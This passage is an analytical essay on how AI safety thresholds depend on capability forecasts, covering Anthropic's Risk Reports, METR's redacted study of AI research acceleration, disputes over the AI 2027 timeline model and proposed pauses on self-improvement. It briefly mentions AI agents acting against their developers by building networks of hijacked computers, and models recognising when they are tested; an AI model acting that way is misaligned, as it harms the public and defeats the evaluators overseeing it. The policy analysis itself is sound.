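In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the fixed testing interval with "Risk Reports", published every three to six months, which cover its models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Under the July 2026 version, a report may describe the models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy doesn't define "significantly" numerically, and Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a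 model has passed a threshold.

Google's alert thresholds still depend directly on a forecast of how much a model can improve before its next full assessment.

### How long a safety margin lasts

The calculation is simple if ability grows exponentially. Let $d$ be the time it takes for ability to double and $T$ the time until the next test. Between tests, ability grows by a factor of

$$g=2^{T/d}$$

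Suppose a developer measures ability by the time horizon for cyberattacks and believes that a horizon of 20 hours would be dangerous. It leaves a twofold margin, so it adds safeguards once a model reaches 10 hours. A model that narrowly misses this level today must not reach 20 hours before the next test. The table shows how much the horizon grows for three of the doubling times that AISI and METR have estimated:

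| Time until the next test | Doubles every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.78 |
| 6 months | 1.68 | 2.42 | 3.17 |
| 7 months | 1.83 | 2.81 | 3.85 |

Over six months, a twofold margin is large enough if the horizon doubles every 8 months, but not if it doubles every 4.7 months. At the faster rate, a model just below 10 hours would reach about 24 hours, past the dangerous level. AISI revised its estimate from 8 months to 4.7 within about three months. A developer that had used the November 2025 figure to set a six-month margin could have learned halfway through that the margin was too small and tested at once, but only if it was tracking the forecast as well as its own models.

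A margin of $m$ lasts for $d\log_2 m$, so a twofold margin lasts one doubling time. That is long enough in all three columns if the developer tests every three months. The seven-month row assumes that a report describes a company's models as they were a month before publication and that the next report comes six months later. Anthropic's separate analyses of new models should shorten this gap if the company recognises when a model is significantly more capable.

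The old sixfold buffer gives a similar result. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it grows threefold in six months, well within the buffer. If the rate of progress doubles, effective compute grows ninefold in six months and exceeds the buffer. So the buffer would have failed in just the situation that Anthropic's AI research threshold is meant to detect.

These figures assume that the tests are accurate and that safeguards are ready as soon as a model triggers them. If the true horizon may be twice the measured one, the margin needed over six months rises to 3.4 on the slowest trend and 4.8 on the middle one. An error of that size is quite possible, since METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the developer also needs three months to install safeguards, the margin has to cover nine months of growth even if the test is perfect. The horizon would grow 2.2 times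 in that period on the slowest trend, so the twofold margin would be too small in every column.

A larger margin also has a drawback. With a fourfold margin, the developer in the example would add safeguards at 5 hours. If the horizon doubles every 8 months, that is 16 months before a model would become dangerous. During that time, the safeguards might block legitimate users or delay releases.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

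Anthropic's AI research threshold includes a forecast in its definition. Under the July 2026 version, a model reaches the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, meaning that Anthropic would "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The company compares the present rate with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to the research, and with the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

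A footnote defines doubling as making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity isn't enough, since twice as much work does not necessarily produce twice as much progress.

The wording has changed several times this year. In February the baseline was AI progress from 2018 to 2024. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be met if progress stayed constant only because help from AI offset a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges in its changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

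The earlier threshold, which concerned fully automating the work of a junior researcher, had also been hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but warned that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like.

Crossing the threshold wouldn't automatically stop development. Anthropic plans security research projects, thorough logging of its AI development and systematic checks on the models' behaviour. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions, the company must also get an outside review. It commits to delaying development only under certain conditions, for example if it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

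### METR's study of Anthropic

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

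The company gave METR 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, to examine its internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how a small team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

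METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, as thezvi reports. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR thought they could not explain why it had lasted.

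Employees reported a much larger effect on their own work. Users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. These figures came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long a task would have taken without help. Even an accurate figure would not mean that progress was 12 times as fast, because researchers still have to wait for experiments, which depend on a limited supply of computing power. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that making the researchers' labour four times as fast would make AI progress only 1.75 times as fast. It puts the actual labour speed-up from an earlier model at about 1.55 times.

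METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that might help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and say where they depended on the missing material. The redactions affect the 80% estimate most, because readers can at least compare the overall acceleration with the scores of public models. METR also reported no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

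In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed, based on her reading of the study and the policy.

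Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for applying the policy, replied that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies "a roadmap". He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where the company stood in relation to the policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

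### How the baseline affects the verdict

METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, so small choices can change the outcome. Its interval includes speeds well below and well above a doubling.

The period used for comparison is one such choice. Suppose a capability index rose by 8 points a year until the end of 2024, by 16 points a year from then until October 2025, and by 24 points a year afterwards:

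| Baseline period | Earlier rate, in points a year | Speed-up since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 8 | 3.0 |
| March 2024 to October 2025 | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| January to October 2025 | 16 | 1.5 |

The numbers in the table are invented, but METR's baseline has the same problem. Models that reason at length before answering arrived during the baseline period, and Epoch AI found that, on three of its four measures, these models improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. A baseline that begins in March 2024 therefore probably averages a slower period with a faster one. Anthropic's policy requires the fastest sustained rate without significant help from AI, which could give a result closer to the table's last row. But the faster period may be too short to contain three generations of models, and AI may already have contributed to the research by then.

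According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR also found that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, which is again twice the earlier pace. The agreement between the two estimates is reassuring, but both baselines mix the slower and faster periods.

The policy also compares the present rate with the rate Anthropic would expect without AI, and this comparison gives a different result. If the old rate was 1, the present rate is 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be running at 1.2. The present rate is then only $2/1.2$, or about 1.67, times what it would be without AI. If both comparisons must show a doubling, METR's central figures don't meet the threshold. This reading is open to dispute because the 80% is tentative, but someone could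 accept METR's estimates and still reasonably disagree with Cotra. Anthropic's verdict may therefore depend heavily on the estimate that outsiders are least able to check.

### How the index and the choice of models affect it

METR found a speed-up of 1.9 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reports. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the estimate fell to 1.4, according to Lorica, possibly because Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its competitors and so its progress sped up more than the industry's. Anthropic's definition refers to the rate of AI progress but doesn't specify whether that means the company's or the industry's, and the choice could determine whether the threshold is met.

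Unreleased models also affect the estimate, which thezvi notes rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when the latest internal models were added. Someone looking only at public models can argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in the rate. Anthropic had fitted a line through its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, roughly five months ahead of the trend, while Claude Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. The later internal models make a single jump less plausible, but outsiders cannot test them.

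An index can also accelerate because of the tests it contains. Epoch's fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. If an index consists mostly of programming and mathematics tests, progress may have sped up in those subjects but not in the "aggregate capabilities" that Anthropic's threshold concerns.

The index can rise at a steady rate even when AI contributes much of the progress. If progress from human work fell from 10 points a year to 4 while AI added 6, the index would still rise by 10 points a year, with AI responsible for more than half. This would not cross the threshold under Anthropic's July wording, because there would be no acceleration to continue.

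## Whether AI safety thresholds should rest on such forecasts

Even with Anthropic's internal data, METR could not say for certain whether AI progress there had doubled. A forecast of what AI will be able to do several years from now is bound to be less certain. Some conclusions of the climate debate apply to such forecasts, but the two fields differ in important ways.

### How AI forecasts compare with climate projections

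Climate modellers can use physics to project conditions nobody has observed. AI forecasters mostly extend fitted trends and have no tested theory of what happens once AI does most of the research. An AI forecast for 2030 is therefore more like a projection of ice-cliff collapse than one of global temperature.

AI forecasters have one great advantage over people who make projections for 2100, which is that they can soon check their forecasts against events. AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. By February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, could compare its first year with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later data raised this estimate to about 75%. But forecasters can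 check only the part of a forecast that has come due, and a curve that fits up to 2026 may still be badly wrong about 2029.

AI developers also read the forecasts and may change course because of them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and its alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). If companies slow down and no dangerous model appears by the predicted date, the forecast may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it. Climate projections also depend on human choices, but Hausfather and colleagues could largely correct the old ones for the emissions that occurred. Doing the same for AI would require a reliable estimate of how much more capable models would have become without the slowdown, and forecasters disagree about that.

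AI forecasters also lack an agreed measure of harm. An engineer can convert a metre of sea-level rise into flooded streets and repair bills, but in AI even the milestones are vague. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the blogger and computational physicist titotal, gives an example. One of the forecasters behind AI 2027 chose ten years, and another six weeks, as the 80% time horizon that would amount to a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person.

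Much of the climate debate also applies to AI forecasts. Forecasters can mistake uncertainty about a growth rate for uncertainty about the whole curve, and agreement between their methods can hide a shared error. The hawkmoth argument matters less, because it concerns models whose equations are nearly right, and AI forecasters have no such equations. The argument from unequal stakes applies only in part. A government that cuts emissions knows the direction of the effect, but some people expect restrictions on AI development to prevent a catastrophe and others expect them to make one more likely.

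### Probabilities of AI catastrophe

A government deciding whether to restrict AI would like to know how likely a catastrophe is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can give a useful estimate.

An insurer can count past accidents among similar drivers, but human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low risk, but only for today's systems, not the future ones people worry about. Nobody has a calculation for AI like the one astronomers use to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to larger ones, and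 can calculate roughly how large an impact would ruin global agriculture.

That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament in late 2022, after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38%.

A good track record isn't enough reason to trust someone's forecasts of rare risks, because Narayanan and Kapoor show that the record can't be used to tell whether the forecaster exaggerates them. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% confident that the first would score higher under a common logarithmic scoring rule. If they forecast the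 same events, luck affects them almost equally and the number falls to roughly 100,000, which is still more than anyone will ever make.

This is a strong argument against putting a figure such as 3% into an expected-value calculation, but a weaker one against restricting AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose. They call restrictions unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander objected that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident about this either. He agreed that governments should prefer policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but thought the policies should also help if it is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but doesn't help a government estimate the risk.

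Climate modellers can usually project what would happen if nobody tried to limit emissions, and compare policies with that baseline. Another reader pointed out that AI has no such baseline, because companies work on making their systems controllable in any case, if only to sell them. It is therefore unclear what forecasters assume about safety work when they give a "probability of catastrophe".

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who have spent much of their careers on climate and nuclear power disputes, recommends examining the specific ways AI could lead to disaster. They expect the useful measures to be less sweeping than either side thinks.

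Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, for which forecasters can build up a relevant record, but warn that a milestone must often be defined narrowly to be checkable. The combined forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought were a poor guide to AI's effects. Most of their argument therefore does not apply to forecasts of when a model will pass some test, which are the kind companies need for their thresholds, but it does apply to any claim that passing the test makes a catastrophe, say, 5% likely.

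Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests asking experts for more than one number. For example, if you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that between one and four sides have a star. The "belief" in rolling a star is therefore 1/6, and its "plausibility" is 4/6. Extrapolating from the three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility comes from ignorance about the die, not from the randomness of the roll.

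Separating belief from plausibility can show what a disagreement is about. In one study, a sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same belief in a catastrophe, 0.05%, and differ only about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. For the concerned group, the plausibility would then be 99.85%. A government would still have to choose between acting on belief, which would mean doing almost nothing, and acting on plausibility, which would mean preparing for the worst. Lohn also concedes that different rules for combining experts' answers can give very different results.

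### The dispute over the AI 2027 model

titotal's main objection to AI 2027 concerns the structure of the model behind its dates. The model starts in 2025 from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Its authors gave roughly 40% of the probability to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and every later one takes 10% less time than the one before. If $H_0$ is the starting horizon, $T$ the first doubling time and $\alpha$ the reduction (here 0.1), the horizon after time $t$ is

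$$H(t)=H_0\left(1-\frac{\alpha t}{T}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

The exponent is negative (about −6.6), so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. This happens at $t=T/\alpha$, or after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon.

The curve therefore predicts a superhuman coder before 2030 almost regardless of how capable AI is now. Suppose the milestone is a horizon of ten working years, at 2,000 hours a year. The curve reaches it in about 37 months from a starting horizon of 15 minutes, and in about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, which is 60 billion times shorter. If the horizon kept doubling every 4.5 months, starting from 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would delay the milestone by more than 13 years.

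Past data could not justify choosing one curve over the other. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fitted very closely. For 2030, one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of a few months.

The model also did badly in a kind of hindcast. In the model, AI speeds up AI research. When titotal ran its formula backwards, the result implied that progress was more than 50% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the model's authors had estimated the speed-up from AI at between 3% and 30%.

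A second version of the forecast fitted a logistic curve to scores on a test of research engineering, to estimate when AI would reach a score of 1.5. The forecasters guessed that scores would level off at 2.0, and reported that a ceiling anywhere from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. But all these ceilings are above 1.5, and with a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never have reached that score. Frigg and colleagues made the same complaint about the tests of UKCP09's initial weights. titotal also found that the simulation used the forecasters' own estimates of the date instead of the fitted curve.

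Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo replied that the central conclusion still held, and that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model well. They defended the accelerating curve partly by arguing that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks may be easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks, because very long tasks may differ less in difficulty. They agreed that more testing against data was desirable, but thought it impossible for now without leaving out important factors. They still considered the model the best available.

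Smith's objection to that defence of climate models also applies here, because the best of several poorly supported models may still be unfit for choosing a date. titotal proposes no other forecast and recommends plans that are "robust to extreme uncertainty". This is sensible advice, but a planner still has to decide which futures the plan should be robust against.

The forecasts have changed repeatedly. In mid-2025 Lifland delayed his estimated dates by about two years. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the forecasters' next model had 33 parameters. Changing only the one that sets how strongly growth accelerates could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

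In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that disagreement about the curve could lead to "vastly different predictions". They added two methods that depend less on the curve, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and his colleagues found somewhat encouraging. Their individual medians ranged from November 2027 to January 2030, and Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

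METR's study of Anthropic upset these forecasts within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from its figures, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. All of them now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

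The new date is close to the original scenario's, but that doesn't show the original curve was right. For one of their new forecasts, Lifland and colleagues kept the existing model and selected only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Those runs were very unlikely under the model, so its structure may well be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues are considering changes to it. Their simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The revision also relies heavily on METR's single, uncertain estimate.

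Still, events have tested some of the rival curves quickly. titotal's critique ended with six curves that arguably fitted the data in June 2025, with superhuman coders arriving anywhere from 2026 to never. The two fastest predicted that AI would have an 80% time horizon of at least six weeks by the middle of 2026. METR was reporting only about one working week in November, and that was on its easier 50% standard. The slowest of the steady exponentials, which doubled every seven months, has proved too slow. Climate scientists may have to wait decades to rule out rival ice-sheet projections this way.

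### What a short forecast can support

A safety threshold need not depend on any of these dates. If a company must add safeguards once a model reaches a measured level of ability, it needs a forecast only to decide how early to test and prepare. Over the few months this involves, the disputed curves barely differ. The table shows how much the time horizon grows if the first doubling takes 4.5 months:

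| Period | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 12 months | 6.3 times | 7.7 times |
| 36 months | 256 times | about 40,000 times |

A developer that tests every three months can ignore the argument about acceleration. It still needs a safety margin to account for the doubling time and the possibility of a sudden jump, but it can check the doubling time against each new model. The Thames plan uses sea-level projections in much the same way.

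Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested checkpoints of this kind. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, a company whose model reached a defined level of capability would have to show that the model had specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it.

Waiting for proof of danger could leave too little time to act. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports Amodei's September 2026 warning that AI agents acting against their developers' intentions could, within six to 12 months, build lasting networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is itself a forecast from the head of a company that the resulting rules would affect, but the case for acting early doesn't depend on it. If a law takes two years to pass, the time horizon for cyberattacks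 will be eight times as long by then, even at the slower of AISI's two growth rates. A law drafted only after an attack would therefore apply to very different models from those involved in the attack.

Even a very rough probability can justify cheap preparation. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100,000 and a measure would cut its probability by a tenth. The measure is worth 10 to the sceptical group in Lohn's example, who put the probability at 0.1%, and 2,500 to the concerned group, who put it at 25%. Both groups should want it if it costs 5. If it costs 500, they will disagree, and no existing forecast can resolve the disagreement.

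In August 2026, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, applied similar reasoning to the automation of AI research. Each measure is meant to cost little, or to bring clear benefits, even if that automation and its risks prove unlikely. This resembles the search in robust decision making for plans that perform reasonably well across many models. The paper recommends giving the government more information about automated research and developing ways to verify international agreements. It also recommends setting thresholds for when such research becomes dangerous, so that the government could encourage companies to move resources to safer work when they are reached. The approach still needs estimates of what each measure will cost, and low-cost measures may not be enough if the concerned group is right.

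### Policies that need less forecasting

More frequent testing replaces part of the forecast with a measurement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, plan regular tests on long, open-ended tasks, including AI research, as an early warning that AI may be about to improve itself. In the first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, so they can examine the training process as well as finished models. Both proposals assume that the tests reveal what a model can do, although models are getting better at recognising tests. They also assume that ability won't jump too far between rounds of testing.

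When a forecast may be wrong, a company can prefer steps it can undo. Anthropic can start training its next model in January or extend the delay, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. If it published a model's weights, it could never recall the copies. But a company can't always undo the effects of a delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Delaying a release also doesn't help if the danger arises before then, for example because someone steals the model or it does harm while working inside the company.

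RAND (2026) recommends making resilience the central goal of AI policy because leading experts disagree strongly about AI's future. Resilience means the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that can keep working after a cyberattack is better off whether or not the attacker used AI, and whether the attack comes in 2027 or 2035.

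A policy of resilience doesn't require predicting a date, but it does depend on how fast change comes. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of human and organisational change, more than the progress of AI itself, to limit how quickly AI transforms society. If they are wrong, institutions may not have time to adapt. Somebody also has to decide which shocks to prepare for, and resilience is little use against a catastrophe from which nobody can recover.

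In November 2026 Amodei proposed a legal limit on how fast AI can help improve itself. Freedom Bunker reports that he wants the US Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new, much stronger model may help build the next one. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already has a 14-day version, which exempts safety work. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reactor's chain reaction from running out of control.

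Such a wait would limit the feedback whatever curve AI ability follows. Suppose the first generation of models takes six months to build, and each generation cuts the next one's building time by 20%. Without a wait, the building times are $6+4.8+3.84+\dots$, which never add up to more than 30 months, so this trend also reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ten generations take about 27 months. With a three-month wait between generations, they take about 54 months, and there can be at most about four generations a year. Anthropic's 14-day rule would still allow up to 26 a year.

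The wait limits the number of model generations but not how much more capable each one is. Regulators would have to decide when a model is "much stronger", which would raise the disputes about capability indexes again. Older models could still help with research during the wait. The length of the wait is also based on the assumption that evaluators can find a serious fault within 60 to 90 days. Experience with earlier models can inform that estimate because it concerns how evaluators work.

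Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan relies on trustworthy regulators and would favour companies that can afford many lawyers. By contrast, thezvi considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and criticises the assumption that careful operations and moderate caution can make the risks acceptable. If thezvi is right, 90 days of study might not make it safe to let the model build its successor.

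The proposal also depends on what competitors do. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each 90-day wait delayed American companies by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not wait, the lead would be gone after two to four generations.
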